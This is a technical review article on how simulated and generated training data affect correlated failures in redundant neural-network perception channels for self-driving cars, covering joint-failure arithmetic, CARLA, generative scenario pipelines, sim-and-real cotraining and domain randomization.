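# Simulated and generated training data in redundant machine-learning systems: added diversity and shared faults

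## Redundant channels and why their training data matters

In safety engineering, redundancy means giving the same task to more than one component so that a machine can still finish the task if one fails. In cars and robots that perceive their surroundings with learned software, the redundant components are often neural networks, and what a network can recognise depends on the examples its developers trained it on. Some of those examples are synthetic data, which come from a simulator or a generative model rather than recordings of the world. Synthetic data can cover situations that no test drive captured, but it can also cause two networks to make the same mistake, in which case the second cannot compensate for the first.

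A hypothetical car has two neural networks that detect people. One uses camera images, and the other uses data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance from the reflections of its laser pulses. The car brakes if either network detects a person in its path. The manufacturer trained both networks partly on recordings from test drives and partly on scenes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Every part of this design is commonly used.

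Each detector is a channel, meaning one of several components that do the same safety task in parallel. Under the brake-if-either rule, the car fails to brake only when both channels miss the same person. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) points out that this rule increases false alarms in committees of pedestrian detectors, since the car brakes for every false detection by either channel. Jack Weast of Intel argues that false alarms mostly reduce comfort, as long as the drivers behind keep their distance. Because misses are the errors that kill people, the arithmetic below deals with them.

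### Common causes

Redundancy works well against faults that affect one component at a time. If mud covers a camera lens, the lidar keeps working. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses low sun, which blinds a camera while a radar keeps measuring range, as an example of sensors degrading more or less independently.

Redundancy works badly against a common cause, a single fault or condition that makes two or more channels fail together. The same paper describes several that have nothing to do with learning. Software that freezes frames or delivers them late corrupts the data before the system can compare the channels. A calibration fault shifts the sensors' positions relative to one another, though each sensor still appears healthy on its own. Engineers who follow road-vehicle safety standards call the search for such causes dependent failure analysis.

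Training data can also be a common cause of failure, and the resulting fault is systematic. A random fault, such as a cable working loose, affects one unit at a time, and a spare covers for it. A systematic fault is part of the design, so every unit of that design has it from the start. If the same camera network runs on two computers, the system will keep working when one computer fails. But if the network cannot recognise a particular person, both copies will miss that person every time, because they compute the same function of the same image. Training a second network from scratch on the same examples helps less than one might hope, because its weights differ but its training data has the same gaps.

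The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a learned component's training examples as taking the place of the written functional specification that a conventional component has. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and lidar point cloud. Two networks trained on the same examples therefore have the same gaps in their specification.

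Training data can be faulty in several ways. It may have a coverage gap, meaning that a situation that occurs in use is missing or rare in the data. Even when rare cases are present, learning methods tend to favour the common ones and make more mistakes on the rare ones. A network may also learn to rely on an irrelevant feature that happens to accompany the right answer. The National Academies cite a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Finally, the people who draw boxes around objects in the training images sometimes forget a box or put it in the wrong place.

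A camera network and a lidar network can share faults from their training data even though their sensors differ. If the manufacturer never recorded a person lying on the road at night, that case is missing from both the images and the point clouds. If both networks learn from the same bounding boxes, a forgotten box around a person trains both to detect nobody there.

### How much a small correlation costs

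In this example, an input is one encounter with a person in the car's path, and each of the two channels misses the person with probability p. The joint failure probability is the probability that all channels, here both, fail on the same input. F₁ and F₂ are the two channels' results, coded as 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. Their product F₁F₂ equals 1 only when both channels miss, so its average, written E[F₁F₂], is the joint failure probability. If the misses were independent, this probability would be p².

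The error correlation r measures how far the misses depart from that. It is the Pearson correlation between F₁ and F₂: their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is E[F₁F₂] − p². A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), so when both channels have the same p, the product of the two standard deviations is also p(1 − p). This gives

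r = (E[F₁F₂] − p²) / (p(1 − p))

and, after rearranging,

joint failure probability = r·p(1 − p) + p² ≈ r·p + p².

The approximation drops the factor 1 − p, which is very nearly 1 for any useful detector. Gottschalk and colleagues derive the same expression and a version for channels of unequal quality.

Now let p be 0.0001, so that each channel misses one person in 10,000.

| Error correlation r | Joint failure probability | Roughly one in | Improvement over a single channel |
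|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.00000001 | 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000002 | 50 million | 5,000 times |
| 0.01 | 0.00000101 | 1 million | 99 times |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 0.00006 | 17,000 | 1.7 times |
| 1 (identical failures) | 0.0001 | 10,000 | none |

A correlation of 0.01, which most of statistics would treat as zero, here makes the pair about a hundred times more likely to fail together than if their failures were independent. The table includes 0.6 because Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations close to that between image classifiers.

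A correlation of r = 0.01 can arise from one rare situation that both detectors are certain to miss, such as a person lying flat on the road. If this happens once in a million encounters, and each channel misses about 100 people in that million, then about one in a hundred of each channel's misses is shared. As long as the other misses are independent, that one situation accounts for nearly all of the joint failures.

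As the car's channels improve, the same correlation does more damage relative to independence. The formula makes the joint failure probability about 1 + r/p times the p² that independence would give. A correlation of 0.01 therefore doubles the joint failures when p = 0.01, but multiplies them by about a hundred when p = 0.0001. Once the r·p term dominates, cutting each channel's failure probability tenfold cuts the pair's only tenfold, instead of the hundredfold that independence would give. To get anything like the full benefit of two channels, r has to be about as small as p.

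Adding a third channel does not remove the effect of correlated failures. Gottschalk and colleagues extend the approximation to three channels, assuming a correlation of 0.01 between the failures of the original two and the same correlation between their joint failure and a failure of the third. With p = 0.0001, all three then fail together on about one in 10 million inputs, compared with one in a trillion if they failed independently.

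### Mobileye's argument from independence

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, has publicly based a safety case on the p² term. The common industry design combines camera, radar and lidar data into one picture of the surroundings. According to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), sensors in such a design complement one another but are not real back-ups, because the picture relies on all of them. Mobileye therefore splits its sensors into a camera channel and a radar-and-lidar channel. Each channel must detect everything relevant by itself, and the company ran two fleets of development cars to show that a car could drive using either channel alone. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared the arrangement to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at the same moment.

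Much of the appeal of redundant channels is that they can reduce the amount of validation data needed. To show directly that a car is several orders of magnitude safer than a human driver, a company would need hundreds of millions of hours of data. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* puts the need at tens of thousands of hours if the company can validate each channel separately. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, written when Intel owned Mobileye, gives an example in which each of two channels has one safety-relevant failure in 10⁴ hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 10⁸ hours, ten times the target of 10⁷.

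The design depends on that multiplication. Mobileye states in its safety methodology that separating the sensor types increases independence, in the sense that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities of missing it. But if the channels in Weast's example have a correlation r of 0.01, the pair fails about once in 10⁶ hours, ten times as often as the target of once in 10⁷ hours. To meet the target, r would have to stay below about 0.0009.

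Critics questioned early on whether different sensors' errors are independent. MacSurfer's *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*, the text of a 2018 Ars Technica article, reviews the reasons Mobileye's researchers gave for independence. Radar copes with bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have trouble with bad weather but not with metal objects. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the errors differ because cameras miss objects and lidar detects objects that aren't there. The article found this unconvincing as an argument for full independence. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said of such assumptions, "Someone will have to demonstrate they are true in practice, not just assume them."

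Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that, even if the true correlation is zero, a company would need on the order of 1/p² paired observations to show that r is as small as p. For p = 0.0001, that is hundreds of millions of observations. Testing the whole system directly would take about as much data, so testing each channel separately doesn't reduce the amount needed unless there is some other good reason to believe the channels are independent.

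Mobileye's argument about fog and metal is decent as far as the physics of sensing goes, but it doesn't apply to what two detectors learned from their examples. If both learned from scenes in which nobody ever lies on the road, both may miss a person lying there, even though one uses a camera and the other lidar. Mobileye has since broadened its case. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) calls a long average time between failures critical but insufficient, and adds a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risk. The product of two probabilities is still the clearest published statement of the expected benefit of redundancy.

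### Where synthetic data comes from

The manufacturer can fill some coverage gaps with more driving, but some situations, such as a child falling in front of a moving car, are too rare to wait for and too dangerous to stage. The National Academies accept that simulation is often necessary for such cases, but warn of the mismatch between simulated training data and the real world, commonly called the sim-to-real gap.

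The oldest source is the hand-built simulator. Artists make 3D models of streets, cars and people, programmers write rules for how light, sensors and vehicles behave, and the computer calculates what each sensor would record. The user has complete control over the scene and can, for example, have a child step out from behind the same van a thousand times, at a different speed each time. The simulator supplies the correct label for every frame because it sets the child's position. However, the simulated world includes only the objects and behaviour that people thought to build into it.

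Reconstruction starts from a recording of a real drive instead. NVIDIA's NuRec software turns recorded sensor data into a 3D scene, which developers can then render from viewpoints that the original car never had. One common method represents the scene as many soft, coloured blobs (Gaussians) and adjusts them until the rendered pictures match the recorded ones, which makes the street look realistic. Away from the recorded path, the software has to fill in missing detail, and this causes visible flaws. NVIDIA offers another model, Fixer, to repair them, so some of what a detector receives from a reconstructed scene may have been generated by a neural network rather than derived from the recording.

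Generative models produce images or video themselves, after training on large amounts of real footage. Many are world models, which learn to predict or generate what happens next. NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer takes a structured description of a scene, or the output of a simulator, and generates realistic versions with new lighting, weather and terrain. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* describes turning one driving scenario into hundreds. NVIDIA has also released a dataset with 40,000 clips generated with Cosmos. Artists don't have to model details such as snow, but nobody has written down the rules by which the model generates them either, so developers can find its errors only by examining its output.

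### What CARLA contains

CARLA, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2017, began as a hand-built simulator. Its current version, CARLA 1.0, runs on the video-game engine Unreal Engine 5.8. TIER IV (2026), the company behind the open-source driving software Autoware, announced in November 2026 that it had helped make CARLA and Autoware work together. CARLA's home page lists 3D assets that include 15 maps, 26 vehicles, 37 pedestrians and 82 props. Users can change the weather and add their own assets.

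In the CARLA simulator, a server program computes the physics, including how vehicles move, and renders what the sensors record. Separate client programs control the vehicles, the people and the conditions. The traffic manager drives all the vehicles except the one under study, and a scenario runner plays out prepared traffic situations, according to CARLA's documentation.

The sensor models include cameras, lidar and radar. The lidar model uses ray casting, which traces straight lines from the sensor into the 3D scene and returns the points where they hit something. According to CARLA's code reference, the default settings are 32 lasers, a signal that weakens with distance at a fixed rate, some dropped returns and zero noise. CARLA also generates labels for every frame automatically, including each object's outline, distance and bounding box.

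Much of this machinery serves both channels of the two-detector car. When one of the 37 pedestrians crosses a simulated street, the camera model renders that figure and the lidar model casts rays at it. The labels for the image and the point cloud come from the same scene. If the figure's build or gait is wrong, it is wrong in both training sets. An artifact is a regularity like this, which comes from the tool and does not hold in the world.

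More than 150,000 developers use CARLA, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA Opens Portals to World of Robotics With New Omniverse Libraries* (2025). Among them, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, trained driving agents purely on synthetic data in CARLA maps and came close to the best results on planning benchmarks. The three sources of synthetic data can also be combined. MattRoweEAIF (2025), in *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, announced that CARLA now integrates both NuRec and Cosmos Transfer, so a developer can load a reconstructed street into CARLA or use Cosmos to change the look of a CARLA drive from a text prompt. The altered drive may look nothing like the original but still have its people standing where CARLA put them.

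### The trade

The car's two detectors can share a cause of failure even without simulated training data. If the recorded drives contain nobody lying on the road, both channels have the same coverage gap, which accounted for nearly every joint failure in the example above. Adding CARLA scenes with people lying on the road could close that gap. But both networks would then also train on the same human figures, simulated physics and labels, and an artifact in any of these could make both channels miss people whom at least one of them used to detect.

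Testing each channel separately can hide a rise in the misses they share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on simulated scenes halves each channel's misses, from 100 per million encounters to 50, but raises the misses shared by both channels from one per million to five. The car fails to brake only when both channels miss, so it now fails five times as often, even though each channel misses half as often. With other numbers, the same scenes could make the car much safer. The result depends on whether the synthetic data removes a larger common cause of failure than it adds.

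## Filling coverage gaps with generated scenarios

If a situation appears in one of every 100,000 recorded frames, a million frames contain about 10 examples of it. At ten frames a second, all 10 may come from a single encounter. Collecting 10,000 examples on the road would take a billion frames, or about 28,000 hours of driving. A simulator can generate all 10,000. Adding them to the million recorded frames raises the situation's share of the training data from 0.001% to about 1%.

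Some situations are far rarer than that. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings found fewer than five clips of trucks hauling large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind.

Scenario generation means producing situations that the existing data doesn't cover, by sampling, searching or prompting. Training a detector on ten thousand copies of one rendered scene would improve it little more than training it on one copy, so much of the work is deciding how the scenes should differ.

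### Sampling, searching and prompting

A developer who wants scenes of people lying on the road first lists the conditions to vary, such as posture, clothing, distance, street lighting and the car's speed. A program picks a value for each condition, and the simulator renders and labels the scene. The developer then mixes these scenes with real recordings for training.

The simplest way to pick values is at random. Jadon, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset this way in *RealDriveSim*, using software from Parallel Domain, a simulation company that employed several of them. Their script places road users on one of 10 maps and randomly picks the weather and time of day. The software then simulates a camera and two lidars and labels each pixel and lidar point with one of up to 64 classes. Only 92 of the dataset's 6,689 short sequences take place at night, so random sampling can also leave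 a coverage gap if its settings make a condition rare.

Random sampling also needs many more scenes as the list of conditions grows. Five conditions with ten settings each make 100,000 combinations, and 10,000 random scenes cover less than a tenth of them. The detector will already handle many of those scenes.

A search concentrates on the scenes that a detector gets wrong. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this in rounds. Each round runs a camera-based detector on recorded scenes that it didn't train on, picks the 75 with the lowest scores, and identifies up to four kinds of object that the detector detects badly in each. For each of the 75, it finds 16 training clips with a similar road layout and similar motion of the car. An AI agent built on GPT-6 edits the first frame of each clip, for example by inserting a motorcycle or adding rain, and a video generator turns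 the edited frame into a labelled clip. The detector trains on the new clips along with the real data, and the next round starts from the scenes it still gets wrong.

In a car with a camera channel and a lidar channel, a search guided only by the camera network's misses will produce many scenes in which the lidar network would have detected the person anyway. The most valuable scenes for the pair are those that both networks miss, and finding them requires running both networks on every candidate scene.

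Prompting starts from a description. Given a phrase such as "portable traffic lights", *SynthDrive* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2025) finds matching pictures in driving recordings or on the web, builds a 3D model from a single picture in about half a minute, and places the model on a recorded street with suitable light and shadow. Someone still has to think of the object to add, but no artist has to model it.

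### A roundabout in Ann Arbor

*TeraSim-World* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a location on the map, such as a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The program downloads the road layout from OpenStreetMap and can get current traffic speeds from the navigation company TomTom. It estimates how much traffic to simulate by comparing those speeds with the speeds on an empty road.

The next step is to simulate moving traffic. Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians follow either fixed rules or a model trained on recorded traffic. They would mostly avoid incidents, so a second program adds hazardous events. Each type of event has a trigger condition, a behaviour such as cutting in or running a red light, and a probability. Wang and colleagues use real crash statistics to control how often these events happen. In the Ann Arbor scene, the car under study waits at the entrance, yields to two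 vehicles, and then enters although a third is already circulating.

At this stage the scene is a set of moving boxes on a road plan. To make it look like Ann Arbor, the program fetches Google Street View pictures in six directions, and GPT-4o describes the buildings and vegetation but not the traffic. Cosmos-Drive, a driving version of NVIDIA's Cosmos models, then generates video from the description and the moving boxes, first for the front camera and then for all six. The six-camera video lasts a little over two seconds. Changing the description gives the same manoeuvre in different weather.

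The boxes can also serve as labels if the generator draws a vehicle in each one. However, when Yao and colleagues had their agent plan all its edits in advance, without checking intermediate results, 117 of 1,248 attempted insertions left the target area unchanged and still passed as successful. Training on these failed insertions would teach a detector to find objects on empty road.

Wang and colleagues present example scenes but no training results, so their work illustrates the method without showing whether training on the scenes helps. Their pipeline produces only video, with no lidar, but the two-channel car can still benefit. If the camera network alone learns to detect people lying on the road, the two channels no longer both miss them, and the lidar network has learned no artifacts from the generator.

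### Mixing simulated and real data

In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) at MIT ran an unusually thorough experiment on mixing real and simulated data. They trained a network to control a robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block across a table to a target position, using images from two cameras. The network learned by imitating demonstrations in which a person steered the real robot or a planning program steered the simulated one.

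Training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

L = α·L_real + (1 − α)·L_sim

L_real is the network's average error on the real demonstrations, L_sim is its average error on the simulated ones, and α is a number between 0 and 1. In practice, the training program draws each example from the real set with probability α and from the simulated set otherwise. If a developer pools 10 real and 2,000 simulated demonstrations, α is about 0.005 and the real ones have little effect on training. Raising α makes the program repeat the real demonstrations more often, but the network may then memorise them.

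With 10 real demonstrations and no simulated ones, the robot succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts. The best mixture raised that to 14 of 20. With 50 real demonstrations, success rose from 10 of 20 to 19 of 20. With 150, the robot succeeded every time without any simulated data. Choosing the best of several mixtures slightly overstates the gain, but with 10 or 50 real demonstrations every mixture did better than real data alone. Success fell steeply as α approached zero, so even a small share of real data made a large difference. Mixing also worked better than training on simulated data first and real data afterwards.

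To run 200 attempts per network instead of 20, Wei and colleagues used a second simulator, with different physics and lighting, as a stand-in for reality. Success rose with the number of demonstrations from the first simulator and then levelled off, and only more demonstrations from the second raised the maximum success rate. According to their fitted curves, doubling the demonstrations from the first simulator cuts the squared error of the predicted actions by about 18%, while doubling those from the second cuts it by about 33%.

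Wei and colleagues found that networks that did well on the real robot processed simulated and real images differently. They trained small classifiers, or probes, on the networks' internal activations to identify whether an image was simulated or real. Probes on the layer that encodes the camera images were right every time, and probes on the last layer were right 74% to 93% of the time. The distinction is useful to the network because the block slides differently in the simulator and so needs a different push.

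This explains why perfect rendering slightly lowered success in the two-simulator experiment, where the researchers could make the images match exactly while leaving the physics different. The network then could not tell from the images which physics applied. Adding a marker of each example's source restored the lost performance, and identical images helped when the physics also matched. Accurate physics mattered more than accurate images. Networks whose simulated data had the right physics did 15.5% better.

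A model may therefore keep its simulated and real behaviour apart, but the simulated data can still be useful. Wei and colleagues compared the real robot's actions with the nearest examples in the training data. Most resembled real demonstrations, even though there were ten times as many simulated ones. The rest resembled simulated demonstrations, which the researchers think filled in for positions the real ones hadn't covered. A manufacturer would want simulated data to fill a coverage gap in the same way.

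Learning from simulated scenes may be harder for a pedestrian detector than for the robot, whose real demonstrations showed the same kind of block on the same kind of table as the simulated ones. If people lying on the road appear only in rendered frames, the detector could learn to recognise them by posture and rendered appearance together, and then miss a real person lying there. Testing on more rendered frames would not reveal this problem, so the test has to use real images and point clouds.

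*RareBoost3D* (Lin, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated lidar dataset with extra objects from rare classes. To prevent the separation, it adds a term to the training loss that pulls together the network's internal representations of simulated and real objects of the same class. The paper reports that the added term significantly improves performance on real point clouds.

Other robotics groups are more optimistic about simulated data. In *HyperSim*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of weighted loss as the MIT group and expect it to push a network towards features that simulation and reality share. They also widen coverage by moving the target object up to 20 cm along each axis just as the simulated gripper reaches it, so that the data includes recoveries. Their better network succeeded in 75% of bin-sorting attempts after training on simulated data alone, and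 in 95% after they added a small set of real demonstrations. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), a company's account of its own technology, reports that robots learned complex manipulation with no real training data. However, the simulations start from a capture of the real task, including demonstrations, so the method still depends on real data.

### Rare cases in driving data

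Many earlier driving studies overstated the benefit of synthetic data. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that these studies usually trained a detector on synthetic frames and then on real ones, giving it twice as many passes through the data as the baseline trained only on real frames. They gave the baseline the same number of passes on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. It scored 38.4 in mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, averaged over classes. Detectors trained with synthetic data from four earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1.

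Zeng and colleagues still found a benefit when they inserted new 3D objects into recorded scenes instead of regenerating the scenes unchanged. The table gives their result after the longest training and three other results, all from tests on real data.

| Study | Synthetic data added | Measure | Real data only | With synthetic data | Makers of the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 500 clips to 50,000 real ones | Share of tree-hauling trucks detected | 1.0% | 69.7% | Meituan and academic partners |
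| Yao and colleagues | About one frame for every two real ones | mAP on nuScenes | 39.8 | 46.0 | GigaAI and Tsinghua University |
| Zeng and colleagues | 420 samples to 28,130 real ones | mAP on nuScenes | 43.1 | 44.5 | Xiaomi EV and academic partners |
| Jadon and colleagues | Half of each training batch | Overlap of predicted and true lidar points on traffic cones | 7.9 | 42.9 | Parallel Domain, the simulator's vendor |

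In every row, people who built the generator also took part in the test, so independent replication would be worth a lot here.

The largest gain was in detecting tree-hauling trucks. Cheng and colleagues first adapted their generator to the trucks by training it on an equal mix of truck clips and ordinary ones. Detections rose from 1 to 69, out of only 99 labelled boxes in the test set, while the detector's score on ordinary traffic hardly changed (66.8 against 66.7). Because these trucks are so rare, the boxes probably show only a handful of different vehicles, possibly the same ones the generator had learned from.

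Yao and colleagues' gain of about six points is also probably inflated, because they used the same recorded scenes to choose what to generate and to score the detector. Their agent edited only training clips, so the test images did not leak into training, but the synthetic data targeted the same weaknesses that the test would measure. The comparison with untargeted data is still informative. Regenerating the whole training set used twice as many synthetic frames but gained only about two points, and it made the detector worse at finding bicycles. That fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that copies of old layouts add little.

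The gain from synthetic data also depends on how long the detector trains. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the 420 samples added 4.6 points after the shortest training but only 1.4 after three times as much. Pasting in the same objects without realistic shadows and reflections added 4.0 points after the shortest training and nothing after the longest. Some of the apparent benefit of synthetic data is therefore temporary, because a detector trained only on real data catches up with more training.

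The traffic-cone result in Jadon and colleagues' test gives less reason to suspect vendor bias, because a rival synthetic dataset, SynLiDAR, raised the same score to 37.7. However, the score for buildings fell from 76.1 to 71.4, and in a separate test on cars, which are plentiful in real data, the gain was only about half a point. Averaged over all classes, a network trained only on simulated lidar data scored 34.8, compared with 50.6 for one trained only on real data and 58.3 for one trained on both.

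Several other papers make similar but smaller claims. Chen and colleagues, at the driving-technology company Horizon Robotics, report gains of 2 to 4 points of mAP on rare objects, although one of their "rare" objects, a folding traffic sign, already had 160,000 labelled examples. *LTDA-Drive* (2025), from Bosch and Stanford, replaces common objects in recorded scenes with pedestrians and cyclists. It reports a 34.75% improvement on rare classes compared with rival methods, not with real data alone. *VERIA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generates matching camera and lidar examples of rare objects, discards those that fail checks of meaning and geometry, and reports better detection on two public datasets.

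This suggests that targeted synthetic data improves detection of rare objects, by an amount that depends heavily on how scarce the real data was.

However, these studies score one detector at a time, which doesn't show which misses would remain in a car with redundant detectors. Cheng and colleagues' detector still missed 30 of the 99 trucks. A second detector with the same miss rate would miss about 9 of those 30 if its misses were independent, but all 30 if both detectors learned from the same generated trucks and failed on the same real ones.

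### Situations that nobody specified

A random sampler only varies the conditions on its list, and Wang and colleagues' program only injects the kinds of trouble that somebody has defined. Yao and colleagues' search agent can only insert objects and change the weather, and it starts from failures on recorded scenes. If no recording shows a person lying on the road, the detector can't fail on one, so the search can't start from that failure.

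A generator may be unable to produce a situation even when someone specifies it. Cheng and colleagues found that training on general driving data did not make their model reliable at drawing rare objects, so they needed the few real clips of tree-hauling trucks. Hand-built simulators are limited by their stock of 3D models and labels. Jadon and colleagues trained a network only on SHIFT, a dataset made with CARLA, to classify every pixel in an image. On real street images, it scored zero on six of 19 classes, including buses and bicycles. The researchers consider the classes missing from SHIFT a serious handicap.

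Generating more data does not fill a gap left by something the simulator cannot produce. If a simulator has no human figure that can lie down, ten million frames from it will contain nobody lying on the road. Any camera or lidar network that depends on those frames for its rare cases will still have the gap.

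## Domain randomization and what it leaves fixed

A simulator can generate ten thousand scenes of a person on a dark road and render the same detail, such as the sharpness of the person's outline, incorrectly in all of them. A network trained on those scenes may learn to rely on that detail. The usual remedy is domain randomization. The developer varies the simulator's settings at random, so that the network trains on many inaccurate versions of the world and can rely only on what they have in common.

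### The objective

Let ξ stand for all the settings that the developer varies, such as clothing texture, sun position and road friction, and let p(ξ) be the distribution from which a program draws them. A detector f with weights θ makes a prediction from an input x, and the loss ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the label y. Domain randomization looks for the weights that minimise

J(θ) = E_ξ [ E_(x,y) [ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ] ].

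The inner average is over the examples that the simulator generates with one choice of settings. The outer average, which ordinary training in a simulator lacks, is over choices of settings drawn from p(ξ). *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) gives the equivalent for robots that learn by trial and error, which maximise their expected reward over p(ξ).

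A toy detector shows why this works. Suppose its score for "person" is a·s + b·t, where s measures how person-like the shape is and t is some property of the surface texture, measured from its average. The label y is 1 for a person and 0 for anything else. If the program draws t independently of the shape and the label, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

E[(y − a·s − b·t)²] = E[(y − a·s)²] + b²·Var(t).

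When texture, t, varies independently of the label, any reliance on it adds error, so training pushes its weight, b, towards zero. But if every simulated surface has the same texture, Var(t) is zero and b can take any value without affecting the training error. The detector may then make mistakes in the real world, where textures vary. If only the simulated people have a certain texture, t is no longer independent of the label, and relying on it reduces the training error.

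Randomizing textures also penalizes reliance on textures that would be useful in reality. A high-visibility jacket is good evidence of a person, but a detector trained on people in random patterns learns to ignore it.

Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, put the same idea in causal terms. They conclude that the variations don't have to look realistic, but must affect things that vary in the real world without changing the right answer. If a robot has to reach for a red target, for example, recolouring the target would make its training inconsistent. Their proof that a learner can identify the true causes of reward assumes linear relationships and random changes to every variable, so it doesn't cover a simulator that holds one property fixed.

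### From robot noise to random textures

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved neural-network controllers for a simulated Khepera, a small wheeled robot. They ran the simulation with no noise, with the level of noise they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that level. Behaviour in simulation matched behaviour on the real robot best at the measured level.

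Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, explained why extra noise had backfired. The noise was present in every trial, so controllers evolved to depend on it and then failed on the real robot. He proposed changing the simulation between trials, including the amount of noise. In his method, features that a controller may safely use because they correspond to something real should vary a little, to cover modelling errors. Features that exist only because the simulation needs some value for them should vary so much that no controller can use them.

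In one of Jakobi's experiments, a robot had to remember which side a light had been on and turn that way at a T-junction. The simulation modelled the robot's sensors accurately only for a straight corridor. At the junction, the simulated readings changed randomly from trial to trial, yet the evolved controllers still worked in a real maze. Jakobi's condition for success was that the random versions of an arbitrary feature have nothing in common. He admitted that this is hard to ensure in practice and that such features are often hard to spot.

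Tobin, Fong and colleagues brought the method to deep learning in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained networks to locate simple objects, such as a cone or a cube, on a table in front of a robot. Their simulator covered every surface with a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern, and varied the lights, the camera position and the clutter on the table. The simulated images looked nothing like a real room, but the networks located objects in 480 real webcam images with an average error of about 1.5 cm. A robot using two of the best networks picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts.

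Tobin and colleagues then removed parts of the randomization. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures. Training without other objects on the table raised the average error on cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. The properties they kept fixed were just as important. Each object always had its true shape and size, and the table was always at the same height, which let the network work out a 3D position from one camera image. Since colour and texture were useless as cues, the network was left with shape and size. The researchers wanted this because, in this case, those properties were correct.

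### Removing a known artifact

Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, used variation to remove a specific artifact. To detect particular household products, such as one brand of cereal, they cut the products out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of rooms. Pasting leaves faint traces along the edges, which a detector can use to find every product in the training images, but these traces are absent from a real kitchen.

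The researchers tried several ways of blending the edges and tested the resulting detectors on real kitchen images:

| Blending in the training images | mAP on real images |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blurring only | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending only | 58.4 |
| A mixture of methods | 72.4 |
| A mixture, with each scene repeated under different methods | 73.7 |

Poisson blending, which smooths the edges and adjusts the lighting, did worse than no blending when used alone, presumably because it replaced one consistent trace with another. The network did best when it was shown the same scene several times with only the blending changed, which made it clear that blending was unrelated to the label. Dwibedi and colleagues could do this because they knew what the artifact was and had a setting that controlled it.

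Domain randomization often doesn't vary the property that causes the trouble. In *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Alghonaim and Johns (2020) randomized the camera, colours and lights, and compared renderers of different quality. The average position error across the image, measured on real photographs, was 1.4 cm when the rendering had jagged edges and no shadows, and 0.5 cm with the best renderer. Random lighting therefore did not make up for missing shadows, although Tobin and colleagues had shown that crude rendering can be good enough for picking up objects.

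### A bound on the sim-to-real gap

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, worked out how much performance a machine can lose by training this way. They model control as a Markov decision process, in which the machine picks an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the state and action. They treat the simulator as a family of M such processes that differ in those probabilities, for example because the friction differs. Training picks one process at random for each episode of H steps and looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average total reward.

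The gap is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect in the real world, minus what the trained policy collects there. Since each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed H. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, it is at most

D·√(M³·H·log(MH)).

D is an upper limit on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The loss per step shrinks roughly as 1/√H, where H is the episode length, so performance per step in a long episode is close to what perfect knowledge of the world would allow.

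The proof starts by assuming that some policy loses at most C in every member of the family. The trained policy has the lowest average loss over all M members, so its losses add up to at most M·C. None of the losses can be negative, so it loses at most M·C in any single member, including the one that matches the real world.

The rest of the proof constructs a policy with a small C. This policy needs memory because it learns about the world it is in and acts on what it has learned. For example, a policy with memory can brake a car lightly on an unfamiliar surface, register how much the wheels slip and adjust, but a policy that uses only the current state has no record of the slip. Without memory, the worst-case loss can grow in proportion to H.

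The theorem requires the real world to belong to the family, which Chen and colleagues state as an assumption. If the simulator leaves out an effect, such as tyres softening as they heat up, none of the M members matches reality exactly, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover the real world.

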